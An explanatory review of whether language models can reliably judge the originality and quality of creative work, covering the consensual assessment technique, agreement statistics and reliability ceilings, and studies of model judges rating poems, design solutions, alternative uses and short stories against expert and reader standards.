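# Can language models reliably judge the originality and quality of expert work?

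## How expert judgement of creative work is measured

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage of writing. A model judge is a language model used to score, rank or choose between pieces of work, such as poems, stories, research proposals or scientific papers. Developers use model judges to rank competing models at creative tasks, and researchers have started to use them to screen papers. Some also serve as reward models, whose scores are used to train another model or select among its outputs. Models trained on these scores tend to produce more of whatever the judge scores highly.

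How much to trust these scores depends on whether they reflect what experts in a field mean by original and good work, or are just high for any fluent text that resembles writing people already admire. Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) note in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* that models can predict human creativity ratings with impressive accuracy, but that researchers know little about which features of the work drive the predictions.

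No instrument measures originality directly, so every test of a model judge needs a reference standard that the study treats as the right answer. The standard may be expert ratings, readers' votes, the venue that published a paper, or the paper's citations. Psychologists have studied expert ratings for decades and had identified many of their strengths and defects long before language models could grade work.

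### Originality, quality and creativity

Originality is how far a piece of work departs from what already exists, in a way that experts in its field recognise. Quality is how good the work is by the standards of its field, regardless of how new it is. Most researchers take creativity to require both. In 2012, the psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger traced the history of this idea and called it the standard definition of creativity, which requires originality and effectiveness. Other writers say "novelty" instead of "originality", and "value", "usefulness" or "appropriateness" instead of "effectiveness".

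A work can have either originality or quality without the other. A page of words drawn at random from a dictionary is almost certainly new, but it is not a good poem. A metrically perfect sonnet comparing a woman to a rose may be very well made, yet contain only what readers of sonnets have met many times. A single overall score cannot show whether a judge was responding to originality or quality.

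Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, point out that the standard definition of creativity doesn't specify to whom the work must be new and valuable. An idea that seems highly original to an outsider may be commonplace to a specialist. Value is even harder to judge than originality, because creative fields seldom have fixed criteria for it and creative work is expected to contain surprises.

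### The consensual assessment technique

In 1982 the social psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed a way round the problem. Instead of writing down criteria for creativity, researchers would let people who know the field rate the work and see whether they agree. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, keep a conceptual definition for theory (a novel and appropriate response to an open-ended task) and a separate one for measurement. For measurement, a product is creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. The procedure runs like this:

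1. The researcher collects work made in response to an open-ended task. In Amabile's best-known task, people get about 15 minutes to make a paper collage that "makes them feel silly".
2. The researcher recruits judges who know the domain well enough to have formed their own sense of what is good and new in it.
3. The judges work alone. They do not confer, and the researcher gives them no training, definition or rubric.
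4. They rate the pieces against one another, not against the masterpieces of the field, since ordinary participants would all land at the bottom of that scale.
5. Each judge sees the pieces in a different random order. With a common order, effects of fatigue or contrast would hit every judge at the same points and look like agreement.
6. When the task is new, the judges also rate technical skill and aesthetic appeal. If those ratings cannot be separated from the creativity ratings, "creative" may only have meant "well made" or "I like it".
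7. The researcher checks how well the judges agree and, if agreement reaches about 0.70 on a scale explained below, averages their ratings into one score per piece.

Amabile originally required judges to be experts, but the requirement has since loosened. Hennessey and colleagues now ask that judges be at least as familiar with the domain as the people who made the work. Both children and adults can rate collages reliably, but far fewer people are suitable judges of work in physics or computer programming. Eminence is not always an advantage. For example, a Pulitzer jury might be the wrong panel for poems by ten-year-olds.

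Use of the Consensual Assessment Technique varies a good deal. *A Scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) reviewed studies that used it, including one in which two judges rated 439 engineering designs and another with 134 judges from the general public. Rating scales ran from three points to ten, often with no reason given. So when a paper compares a model with "expert ratings", it helps to know how many experts there were, what they were expert in and what they were asked to rate.

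### Experts and novices

Experts are scarce and expensive, so researchers would like to use students instead if their ratings were the same. *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) tested this on 205 poems. College students had ten minutes to write a "SciFaiku", a haiku-like poem of three short lines on a science fiction theme. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity. Both groups read every poem twice, first sorting the poems into low, medium and high and then scoring them from 1 to 6, with roughly equal numbers at each level. They did not have to explain their ratings.

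The averages of the two groups correlated at only 0.22, where 1 means that the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no linear relation. The students were also more generous, with a mean of 4.47 against the poets' 3.09, but generosity by itself does not lower a correlation. (One poem has a listed student average of 6.88 on a scale that stopped at 6, which Kaufman and colleagues do not explain, so the exact student figures deserve a little caution.)

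The students' pooled ratings were highly consistent, and another hundred students would probably have produced much the same ordering. But the standard they shared was different from the poets'. This illustrates the difference between inter-rater reliability, which is how far different judges agree about the same pieces of work, and validity, which is whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. Kaufman and Baer point out that even if non-experts all agreed that *Twilight* was the best movie of the millennium, their agreement would not make it so.

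Poetry turned out to be a hard case. Kaufman and Baer review a range of comparisons, and the gap between experts and everyone else varies widely:

| Work | Raters compared with experts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Short poems | 106 college students | 0.22 |
| Children's collages | Psychologists, compared with artists | 0.44 |
| Films | 129 college students | 0.43 |
| Short stories | 106 college students | 0.71 |
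| Short stories | Gifted student writers | 0.77 |
| Poems | Gifted student writers | 0.78 |
| Drawings | Five psychology-trained raters, after seeing scored examples | 0.87 to 0.90 |

Some familiarity with a field seems to bring people's judgements much closer to those of experts, but greater expertise does not always make experts agree with one another. When Maud Hickey had several groups rate children's musical compositions in 2001, the music teachers agreed with one another, but the three professional composers agreed so poorly that she could not use their ratings.

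For the drawings in the last row, Stephen Dollinger and a colleague showed non-experts a set of drawings with the scores experts had given them. The non-experts then came close to matching expert scores on new drawings. The study used only 20 drawings, and this kind of coaching breaks the rules of Amabile's technique, but training a model on expert verdicts follows the same idea.

Experts earned their standing under the existing rules of their field, so if they define creativity, they may mistake work that changes those rules for work that breaks them. Kaufman and Baer raise this objection themselves. They cite a 1978 study that used scientists' reception of Darwin's *Origin of Species* to argue that younger scientists accepted new ideas more readily, and a later study that found contradictory results. They reply that such upheavals rarely arise in the everyday work that most studies assess,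 and that even during an upheaval nobody is better placed to judge than people in the field. Any later reversal of the verdict would also come from experts.

The reply seems sufficient for haiku written in ten minutes. It is weaker when judges are looking for exceptional work, such as the few research ideas that might open a new direction, because it more or less amounts to conceding that a panel will miss some of them.

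Researchers also disagree about how much agreement among experts proves. Hennessey and colleagues hold that in this method reliability among judges is equivalent to validity by definition, so if appropriate judges independently agree that something is highly creative, it is. Kaufman and colleagues hold that expertise makes it plausible that the ratings are valid, but that experts can still apply inappropriate standards, misunderstand the instructions or have a biased agenda. The second view is more useful for testing language models, because under it an expert panel's ratings are good evidence of a work's quality but can still be wrong.

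### The statistics of agreement

Papers on model judges report agreement in several statistics, and a number that is impressive in one may be mediocre in another.

Correlation, usually Pearson's r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ignores how high the scores are. If one judge gives four poems 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a second gives them 3, 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the two judges gave no poem the same score.

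The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the works rather than from differences between the judges or from noise. Of its several versions, the consistency version ignores the second judge's generosity and again gives 1, while the absolute-agreement version counts that generosity as disagreement and gives about 0.45 for the same eight scores. Cseh and Jeffries stress that a paper should say which version it used, and many do not. Consistency is enough for ranking poems but not for accepting every paper that scores 6 or more, since a lenient judge would let in far too many.

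Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who sort work into categories, such as accept and reject, and corrects for agreement by chance. If p is the observed share of agreement and c is the share expected by chance, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c). For example, if two editors each accept 10 of 100 manuscripts and have two acceptances in common, they agree on 84 manuscripts. Two editors who each accepted 10% at random would agree on 82 on average, so kappa is 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11. Fleiss' kappa extends this correction to more than two raters.

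Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which a judge picks the same item as the reference standard, and guessing gives 50%. If pairs are drawn at random and scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of r between the judge's scores and the reference scores corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to about 60%. The same judge will have a higher pairwise accuracy if researchers select pairs with a wide gap in quality.

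### Pooled ratings and the ceiling on agreement

One expert's scores are noisy, and averaging the scores of several experts removes much of the noise. The size of this reduction follows from a simple model in which each rater's score for a work is t + e, where t is the raters' shared view of the work and e is that rater's own error. The scores are scaled to have a total variance of 1, and r is the share of that variance due to t. If the errors are independent of t and of one another, any two raters' scores will correlate at r.

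Now add up the scores of k raters. The common part becomes kt, with variance k²r. The errors partly cancel, and their sum has variance of only k(1 − r). The share of the total that belongs to the common part is the reliability of the panel:

R = k²r / (k²r + k(1 − r)) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Amabile originally used. Cronbach's alpha, which most studies now report, gives very similar results. With r = 0.3, ten judges give a reliability of 3/3.7, or about 0.81. Three judges give 0.56, which is below the usual threshold of 0.70.

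A correlation of 0.3 between two raters is realistic. The ten poets in the SciFaiku study had an alpha of 0.83, and running the formula backwards gives a correlation of about 0.33 between one poet and another. The students had a higher alpha, 0.94, but there were 106 of them. The correlation between two students was only about 0.12, and a panel of ten students would have had an alpha of 0.58. A high reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of raters.

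The same model gives an upper limit on how well a judge can do. A perfect judge would score every work exactly t. Its scores would have a covariance of r with one rater's scores and a standard deviation of √r, while the rater's standard deviation is 1, so the correlation between them would be r/√r = √r. With r = 0.3, a perfect judge would correlate at only about 0.55 with a single expert and would choose the same item as that expert in roughly 68% of random pairs. Against the average of ten experts, the limit is √0.81, or 0.90, which corresponds to about 86% of pairs.

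Given these ceilings, a correlation of 0.5 is nearly as high as possible if the reference standard is one expert, but well below the maximum if it is a panel of ten. The common claim that a model agrees with experts as well as experts agree with each other is also weaker than it sounds. In this example, two experts' ratings would correlate at 0.3, and a model could match that with little more than half the correlation a perfect judge would achieve.

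The calculation can also show when noise doesn't explain a disagreement between panels. Even if two panels measure the same thing, their ratings can correlate at most at the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For the poets and the students, that limit is √(0.83 × 0.94), or 0.88. Their ratings correlated at 0.22, so nearly all of their disagreement must come from different standards.

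The ceiling applies only if the judge has no information about the individual rater's personal tastes. A model that has learned from one expert's past verdicts can predict part of that expert's "error", so it can in principle exceed the ceiling for that expert without being a better judge of the work.

### How a model judge works

An off-the-shelf judge is a general model that a researcher prompts to act as a judge, with no extra training. Laverghetta and colleagues print a typical prompt in full. It states that the model is evaluating solutions to an engineering design problem and includes the problem. The model must reply in a fixed format, giving scores from 1 to 5 for originality, uncommonness, remoteness from everyday ideas and cleverness, then one or two sentences explaining the originality score. The prompt labels every point on each scale and describes what should count as uncommon,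 remote or clever. The model answers in text, and a program can then extract the scores.

In the other common set-up, pairwise choice, the researcher shows the model two pieces and asks which is better or more original. Careful researchers show each pair in both orders, because many models tend to favour whichever piece comes first, or whichever comes second. With enough of these choices, the researcher can rank all the pieces.

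Scoring prompts and pairwise choice both depart from Amabile's technique. The scoring prompt includes a rubric, which she forbade. It also usually presents one work at a time, so the judge cannot rate the works relative to one another as a human panel does. Pairwise choice lets the judge compare works, but only two at a time.

A trained judge is a model further trained on human verdicts to predict new ones. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used 720 verdicts from three experts, who each answered five yes-or-no questions about originality and flexibility for each of 48 short stories. The researchers trained small models on about four fifths of the verdicts and tested them on the rest, telling the models which expert's verdicts to predict. The predictions correlated with the experts' verdicts at 0.52 to 0.61.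 The correlation was 0.24 for GPT-5, a far larger model that received only a prompt and one example from the same expert.

This apparent gain from training rests on 48 stories and on giving the trained models a "curiosity score", which measures how far an expert's written explanation shifts the model's prediction. Models trained simply to produce the expert's verdict and explanation reached kappas of only 0.11 to 0.17, against 0.36 to 0.43 with the curiosity score. Computing the score requires the expert's explanation, but the description of the testing stage leaves unclear where that explanation would come from for a new verdict. If the models did have access to it, the result is much less impressive, because an explanation tends to reveal the verdict.

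### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Researchers often run a model judge several times and report that it gives the same answer. This is worth checking because some judges fail even this basic test. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the same judge evaluated the same item consistently across three runs only 40% of the time. When the question changed from whether a solution was conventional to whether it was unconventional, about 20% of the verdicts contradicted the earlier ones. The models named in the paper, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may well be more consistent.

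But consistent scores would not show that a language model judges accurately. The model of noisy raters assumed that errors are independent, so that averaging removes them. Repeated runs of one language model share the same training and therefore the same biases. We can write each score as t + b + e, where t is the true value, b is a bias that recurs in every run, such as a bonus for long words, and e is random error. Averaging over runs shrinks e but leaves b unchanged. Suppose a judge's scores contain no random error, and a fifth of their variance comes from t and the rest from word length, which is unrelated to t. Its scores will be identical across runs, but they will correlate with t at only √0.2, or about 0.45. A researcher can get near-perfect repeatability just by setting the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, to zero.

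Asking several models helps only if their biases differ. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024), Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 rated 431 very short stories, some by ordinary people and some by 60 language models. Their agreement about creativity and related qualities was excellent by the usual threshold, with intraclass correlations of 0.86 to 0.94. But they rated the machine-written stories 1.85 points above the human ones on a five-point scale, while human experts rated the human stories 1.25 points higher. Non-expert readers sided with the models, much as the students had disagreed with the experts about the haiku.

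The experts in that study were two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, so the reference standard is weaker than ideal. They could also tell which stories came from a machine 94% of the time, although nobody had told them. This means they were not really blind to authorship, and some of their preference may have been a dislike of machine prose. Even so, the study shows that agreement among model judges cannot replace a comparison with people who know the field.

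A judge can also match expert scores without making the distinctions that experts make. Laverghetta and colleagues had two small off-the-shelf models and 72 people with science or engineering degrees rate the originality of solutions to design problems. A separate group of experts had already scored the same solutions. The models' ratings correlated with the expert scores at 0.60 and 0.67, and at 0.74 and 0.76 after the models were shown three scored examples. The degree-holders' ratings correlated at 0.44 to 0.47. Part of that gap is probably an artefact, since each person rated about 15 solutions and differences in leniency between people add noise that a single model's ratings don't have.

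In the human ratings, uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness correlated with one another and with originality at 0.45 to 0.67, as expected of related but distinct qualities. In the models' ratings, some of the correlations with originality rose to as much as 0.99 once the prompt included examples. Laverghetta and colleagues conclude that the models had better predictive validity but worse construct validity, because they came closer to the experts' originality scores while their separate ratings for cleverness or remoteness added almost no information.

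## Poems and short creative tasks ranked by models

Some of the strongest early evidence for model judges comes from poetry, which untrained readers judge badly. In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) borrowed from the consensual assessment technique and had two off-the-shelf language models rank 90 poems that ordinary readers had already ranked in nearly the wrong order.

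### Ninety poems from three kinds of venue

Carolyn Lamb and colleagues assembled the poems in 2015. They took 30 "good" poems from *Poetry*, a leading English-language magazine, and 30 "medium" ones from magazines that pay $5 to $10 per poem. The 30 "bad" poems came from a beginners' board on an amateur website, where the team picked poems that had received no praise. The quality labels are therefore based on where each poem appeared, and no expert rated the poems for the study.

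Lamb's non-expert readers rated the poems on nine criteria. The Spearman correlation (an ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of scores) between their ratings and the venue tiers was −0.33 for quality and −0.45 for enjoyment. Only their novelty ratings rose with the prestige of the venue, with a correlation of 0.38.

Sawicki and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus (February 2024 version) and GPT-4o (May 2024 version) as judges. They drew 100 batches of 15 poems, five from each tier, and shuffled each batch. The model scored every poem in a batch from 1 to 5, using the whole scale, and ranked the poems from highest to lowest. A poem earned from 15 points for first place down to 1 for last, and its average across batches determined its place in the final ranking of all 90 poems.

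Claude's final ranking for quality correlated with the venue tiers at 0.87, and GPT-4o's at 0.82. The researchers compare the 0.87 with the readers' 0.38, but the first figure measures quality and the second novelty. The gap is wider on quality, where the readers' correlation was −0.33, and narrower on novelty, where Claude's ranking for "innovativeness" reached 0.70.

The researchers calculated the correlation by listing the poems' tiers in ranked order and comparing that list with a perfect one, in which the 30 good poems come first and the 30 bad ones last. If d is the number of tiers by which a poem is out of place, the correlation is 1 − Σd²/120. A correlation of 0.87 means Σd² is 16, so Claude put at most 16 of the 90 poems in the wrong third.

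### Why ranking in batches may help

The same models did much worse when they saw one poem at a time and had to assign it to a tier. Claude was right for 60% of the poems and GPT-4o for 52%, compared with 33% for guessing. Both overused the middle tier, and a GPT-4 version from November 2023 did not rate any poem as bad. A forced ranking prevents a model from avoiding low ratings, because some poem has to come last. It also lets the judge compare the works with one another, as Amabile's method does and most scoring prompts do not.

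But comparison was not enough by itself. When Claude ranked all 90 poems in one prompt, its correlation for quality was only 0.57:

| Question put to the judge | Claude 3 Opus, 90 poems at once | Claude 3 Opus, batches of 15 | GPT-4o, batches of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Whether the text is a poem | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Creativity | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Innovativeness | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

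Long lists seem to have caused the problem. GPT-4o produced a complete ranking of the 90 poems in only 3 of 20 attempts, while both models ranked all the poems in batches of 15 every time. Averaging may also have helped the batch results a little, since each poem appeared in about 17 batches but only 10 full lists. Using the 1-to-5 scores instead of the ranks made little difference for Claude (0.85 for quality).

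Each batch also held five poems from each tier, which guaranteed a wide spread of quality. An editor can't build such batches from submissions without already knowing which ones are good. If most submissions are similar in quality, the method will probably work less well than it did here.

### What the poetry result leaves open

A judge with perfect knowledge of the tiers would give the good poems an average of 13 points per batch, the medium ones 8 and the bad ones 3. Claude's averages for quality were 11.65, 9.06 and 3.33. It placed the amateur poems almost perfectly, but separated poems from the two kinds of magazine only about half as much as a perfect judge would. A judge that identified every amateur poem and guessed on the rest would still score 0.75 on average.

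Claude did better than that, so it could tell the magazine tiers apart to some extent. But the difference between competent and excellent matters most in judging expert work, and venue is least reliable for telling those two apart. Editors have their own tastes and limited space, and a small magazine sometimes prints a better poem than a famous magazine does.

The originality rankings are harder to defend. Sawicki and colleagues defined innovativeness as being unlike other poems and similarity as the reverse, so a ranking for one should roughly invert the other. But both models ranked the good poems highest on both. Claude gave the good poems an average of 10.83 points for innovativeness and 11.22 for similarity. Lamb's readers, despite their unusual taste, distinguished novelty from typicality, with correlations of 0.38 for novelty and −0.37 for typicality.

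The models may have misread "similar to other poems" as "like a proper poem", but one general impression of quality seems to have driven their answers to every question. Claude's ranking for whether a text was a poem at all reached 0.80, higher than its ranking for creativity. The study is decent evidence that these models could sort poems by prestige, but very weak evidence that they could recognise originality.

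The models also seem to have been given each poem's author and title, since the researchers asked for both in each line of the output. Amabile's technique hides the makers' names, and here the names of established poets could have given away the tier. Some of the poems may also have been in the models' training data, since all of them predate the models by about nine years or more. Using unpublished poems without names would avoid both problems.

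The human readers are also a weak benchmark. A random ranking would have scored higher on quality than Lamb's readers did, and the study includes no panel of poets or editors. Sawicki and colleagues report intraclass correlations of 0.90 to 0.99 for the average of ten repeated runs, but all ten runs use the same model and so share its biases.

The age of the models tested is a weaker objection to the result. When the models judged one poem at a time, the correlation rose from 0.34 for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 0.57 for the April 2024 version and 0.62 for GPT-4o a month later. Current models would probably sort these tiers at least as well, though they may also have memorized more of the poems.

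In their published version, Sawicki and colleagues conclude that models can judge poetry effectively and reliably if they do so by comparison. Sawicki's thesis, *The Digital Muse* (Sawicki, 2025), is more cautious. He applied the same two judges to machine-written poems and found that their biases differed significantly. He warns that high scores for such poems may reflect a bias toward "LLM-native" characteristics, and that literary experts need to check them.

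Classical Chinese verse allows a partial check on model judges because its tonal and rhyme rules make one aspect of quality less a matter of taste. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*, Ma, Yao and Haensch (2025) had six open models write 15,000 Tang-style poems and grade one another's work. The models overrated poems that imitated the usual patterns but broke the rules, and their scores diverged from those of experts. However, most of the models were small, and only one expert rated each of the 150 poems in the human check, so the result is weak evidence about stronger judges.

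### Replacing one judge on a human panel

A study with a newer model avoids several weaknesses of the poetry experiment. *Evaluating creative work with artificial intelligence* (Addis, Attanasi and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT 5.2's judgments of 30 anonymous pieces of work with those of a panel of human judges. Professionals in the cultural and creative industries made the pieces with pen and paper in 2015 and 2016, so ChatGPT had probably never seen them.

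Each maker had 15 minutes for one of three tasks:

- to draw a picture that includes three triangles, three squares and three circles
- to get from the number 27 to the number 6 using at least two different operations
- to write a story containing ten given words, among them "forgive", "cow" and "planet"

Four people had rated each work's creativity from 1 to 10, without a rubric. ChatGPT was given similarly minimal instructions and rated each task's ten works together, in 20 separate sessions per task. The table shows the agreement among the human judges (Cronbach's alpha), the rank correlation between ChatGPT's average score and theirs, and the approximate maximum for that correlation (the square root of alpha).

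| Task | Agreement among the four judges | ChatGPT against their average | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Mathematical | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Verbal | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

ChatGPT came close to the ceiling on the drawings but fell well short on the other two tasks, so noise in the human ratings doesn't fully explain the lower correlations there. These results are all very uncertain, because each task had only ten works. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.55 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9.

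Addis and colleagues' main claim is that ChatGPT can replace a human judge without lowering the panel's reliability. The four human judges had an alpha of 0.776 across all 30 works. Addis and colleagues replaced each judge in turn with a single ChatGPT session, using both the most and the least typical session. Alpha stayed between 0.77 and 0.80 in two of the four substitutions and fell to about 0.73 in the other two. The claim is therefore slightly overstated, although the drops are small.

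Adding ChatGPT as a fifth judge is a fairer test of how well it agrees with the panel. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that alpha would rise from 0.776 to about 0.81 if the fifth judge were a person who agreed with the panel as well as its members agreed with one another. Adding ChatGPT raised it to 0.80. The figures for the separate tasks are also close to the formula's predictions, so ChatGPT agreed with this panel about as well as another human would have.

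ChatGPT's judgments were reliable across 20 sessions, with an alpha of at least 0.977 on every task, but this doesn't establish that they are valid. Because the sessions agreed so closely, most of ChatGPT's disagreement with the humans must be systematic.

The human judges gave one story an average of 7.0, tied for second-highest of the ten, but ChatGPT gave it a 4 in all 20 sessions, which was ChatGPT's second-lowest average. In the mathematical task, the humans ranked one answer last, with an average of 2.0, while ChatGPT's average for it was 7.55, the third highest.

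ChatGPT might be right about the story. The human panel consisted of two master's students writing on creativity and innovation management, a postdoctoral researcher in experimental economics and a professional artist. Each had up to 12 hours to judge 360 works, or at most two minutes per work on average. The professionals who made the work arguably knew more about creative practice than most of the judges.

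ChatGPT also gave higher ratings than the humans, which Addis and colleagues suggest might reflect a more inclusive attitude to unconventional work, or just a different use of the scale. The humans rated the mathematical answers lower than the stories and ChatGPT did not, a difference the researchers attribute to a human bias towards the arts. But every human judge rated all three kinds of task, while each ChatGPT session contained only one, so the model could not compare them.

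In a second experiment, ChatGPT rated the same works for overall creativity and for fluency (the number of relevant ideas), flexibility (how many kinds of idea), originality and elaboration. The four ratings accounted for about 94% of the variation in the overall score. Addis and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT weighs several aspects of creativity, and warn that a sparse work built on one very original idea may score too low. But ChatGPT gave all five ratings in one reply, and no human supplied matching ratings, so the five could just as well reflect a single overall impression.

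### How people and models explained originality

Laverghetta and colleagues could test that possibility more directly because both people and models rated the parts of originality in their study of engineering design problems. When the prompt included scored examples, the models' ratings for remoteness, uncommonness and cleverness became largely indistinguishable from their ratings for originality, but the same examples affected people differently.

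Of the 72 raters with science or engineering degrees, 37 first saw three example solutions to the same problem, with scores of 1, 3 and 5, while the other 35 saw no examples. The examples barely improved accuracy, but they made remoteness a significantly weaker predictor of a high originality score. Cleverness seemed to become a stronger predictor, though that change was small enough to be due to chance.

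Each rater also explained every originality score in a sentence or two, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations by the kind of language in them. Raters without examples made more comparisons with other ideas. Laverghetta and colleagues suggest that these raters had to search their memories for known solutions, which drew their attention to how rare or remote an idea was. Raters with examples would have had less searching to do and could consider whether the idea was clever. This is plausible, but it rests on a model's coding of these short explanations, and nobody observed the searching.

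The model judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small models from 2024. When given no examples, their originality scores correlated mainly with remoteness and uncommonness, and less with cleverness. The models' explanations were more formulaic than people's, which were shorter and often began with "I think".

The layout of the prompt may partly explain why the model's ratings merged. The model had to write its originality score before everything else. A language model's earlier scores become part of its input, so it can fit the later ratings to the first. For the same reason, its explanation may be justifying a score it had already given. People also rated originality first and still kept the qualities apart, so the order can't fully explain the merging. Collecting each rating in a separate session would show how much of the effect the order causes.

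### Alternative uses of everyday objects

High agreement is easiest to get on very short answers. In the alternative-uses test, a standard exercise in creativity research, people list unusual uses for a common object. In *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues had four models from 2023 and 2024 write 300 uses for five objects, such as a fork and a paperclip, then judge them all. The models' judgements correlated above 0.7 on average with one another and above 0.77 with the reference standard. The models did not favour their own answers.

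The reference standard was the prompt that had produced each answer, and no human ratings were used. The researchers asked for common uses, for creative uses and, with a long prompt and four scolding follow-ups, for highly creative ones. By this standard, making miniature snowmen out of cotton swabs is less creative than using a swab as a stylus. The long prompt defined more creative uses as both unexpected and practical, and the judging prompts repeated that definition almost word for word. The high correlation therefore shows mainly that a model can recognise answers written to fit a definition it has been given.

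## Prose judged against professional writers

In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues had professional writers and language models assess the same 48 stories. The models' verdicts were almost unrelated to the writers'. Those models are long out of date, but later researchers have reused both the stories and the test.

### Fourteen tests for a short story

The Torrance Test of Creative Writing takes its four headings (fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration) from the psychologist Ellis Paul Torrance's tests of creative thinking. Eight people who write or teach fiction proposed 126 ways to measure a story, and the researchers condensed them into 14 yes-or-no questions. Some concern craft, such as whether the ending feels earned. The three originality questions are whether an average reader would get a unique idea from the story, whether it avoids clichés, and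 whether its form is original. A story's score is the number of questions it passes.

Twelve of the stories came from *The New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story of similar length from a one-sentence summary of each plot. Three experts from a new group of ten then applied the tests to each story without knowing who had written it. The group included creative writing teachers, literary agents and writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree in creative writing.

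The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, compared with 30.0% for Claude's, 27.9% for GPT-4's and 8.7% for GPT-3.5's. Experts agreed moderately on individual tests, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.41, and their total scores correlated at 0.69.

The same three models then answered the same questions, and the researchers compared their answers with the experts' majority verdict. The average kappas were 0.035 for GPT-4, 0.016 for GPT-3.5 and −0.006 for Claude. GPT-4's best result was 0.31, on clichés. The models' leniency might explain such low figures, since a judge that passes nearly every story gets a kappa near zero. Disagreement among the experts can't explain them.

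A high score on these stories would not have proved much either, because a judge could earn one just by recognizing which stories came from *The New Yorker*. Suppose it passed those stories on every test and failed all the others, without assessing their endings or clichés. Going by the pass rates, it would match an individual expert's answer about 80% of the time, with a kappa of a little over 0.5, which is better than the experts did with one another. The models of 2023 failed to pick up even this crude difference.

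Later methods give the judge more help. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025), the judge compares each story with a reference text on each of the 14 tests, in both orders, and the story passes if its average rating clears a cutoff. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Analysis-Judging*, used four 2026 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to score stories under the four Torrance headings. The models' agreement with human scores was 0.36 when they scored directly, 0.58 when they also had a human-written story for reference, and 0.71 with the researchers' own method, in which one model extracts evidence from the story and another scores that evidence without reading the story.

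These figures are quadratic weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near misses on a scale. They can't be compared with the 0.035 from 2023 to measure progress. Direct scoring was also weaker for originality (0.25) than for fluency (0.54). Giving the judge a reference story raised the originality figure to 0.58, but that story shows the judge what a good version looks like, and someone assessing new work rarely has one.

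### Turning edits into training pairs

Training a model to judge writing from expert verdicts takes thousands of verdicts, and experts are expensive. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) avoided this problem by using trained writers' edits to 1,282 machine-written paragraphs. Each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

In one of them, a narrator sits in a car in heavy rain, waiting for a call. Among other changes, the editor cut a clause about the rain "drumming out a rhythm that seemed to match the beat of my heart". The paragraph's score rose from 3.3 to 7.0. This single revision yields four training examples:

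- the original followed by the revision, with the second as the right answer
- the revision followed by the original, with the first as the right answer
- the original alone, with a target score of 3.3
- the revision alone, with a target score of 7.0

A thousand revised paragraphs yielded 4,000 examples, enough to train a small model that judges text but does not generate it. Because the original and revised versions tell the same story, the differences between them isolate what the editor disliked. The method assumes that every revision was an improvement. Every paragraph was also originally written by a machine, so the model mostly learns what a good editor removes from machine prose. This is only part of knowing what makes writing good, and it has little bearing on originality.

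### The Writing Quality benchmark

To test the trained judge, the researchers combined five datasets into the Writing Quality benchmark, which contains 4,729 judgements about which of two texts is better. Four of the datasets include each pair twice, once in each order, so the benchmark has about 3,300 different pairs. The table gives the pairwise accuracy, in percent, of two off-the-shelf judges from OpenAI; Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text; and the best trained judge.

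| Texts compared | Reference standard | GPT-4o | o3 | Pangram | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award-winning authors' paragraphs and machine versions | Author assumed better | 7.5 | 67.7 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| The 48 stories from *Art or Artifice?* | Experts' rankings | 56.2 | 85.4 | 72.6 | 80.6 |
| Machine-written paragraphs and edited versions | Professional writers' rankings | 37.8 | 41.4 | 56.5 | 72.6 |
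| Award-winning authors' paragraphs and MFA students' imitations | Author assumed better | 47.7 | 67.5 | 47.3 | 67.3 |
| Chatbots' creative writing | Users' votes | 55.4 | 59.6 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Average of the five | | 40.9 | 64.3 | 65.0 | 74.3 |

Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that most off-the-shelf judges barely beat guessing. Two others, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, averaged 51.7% and 46.0% accuracy. However, a judge can average near 50% without guessing. GPT-4o consistently preferred the wrong text, choosing the machine version over the award-winning author's paragraph 92.5% of the time, and it had written half of those machine versions itself.

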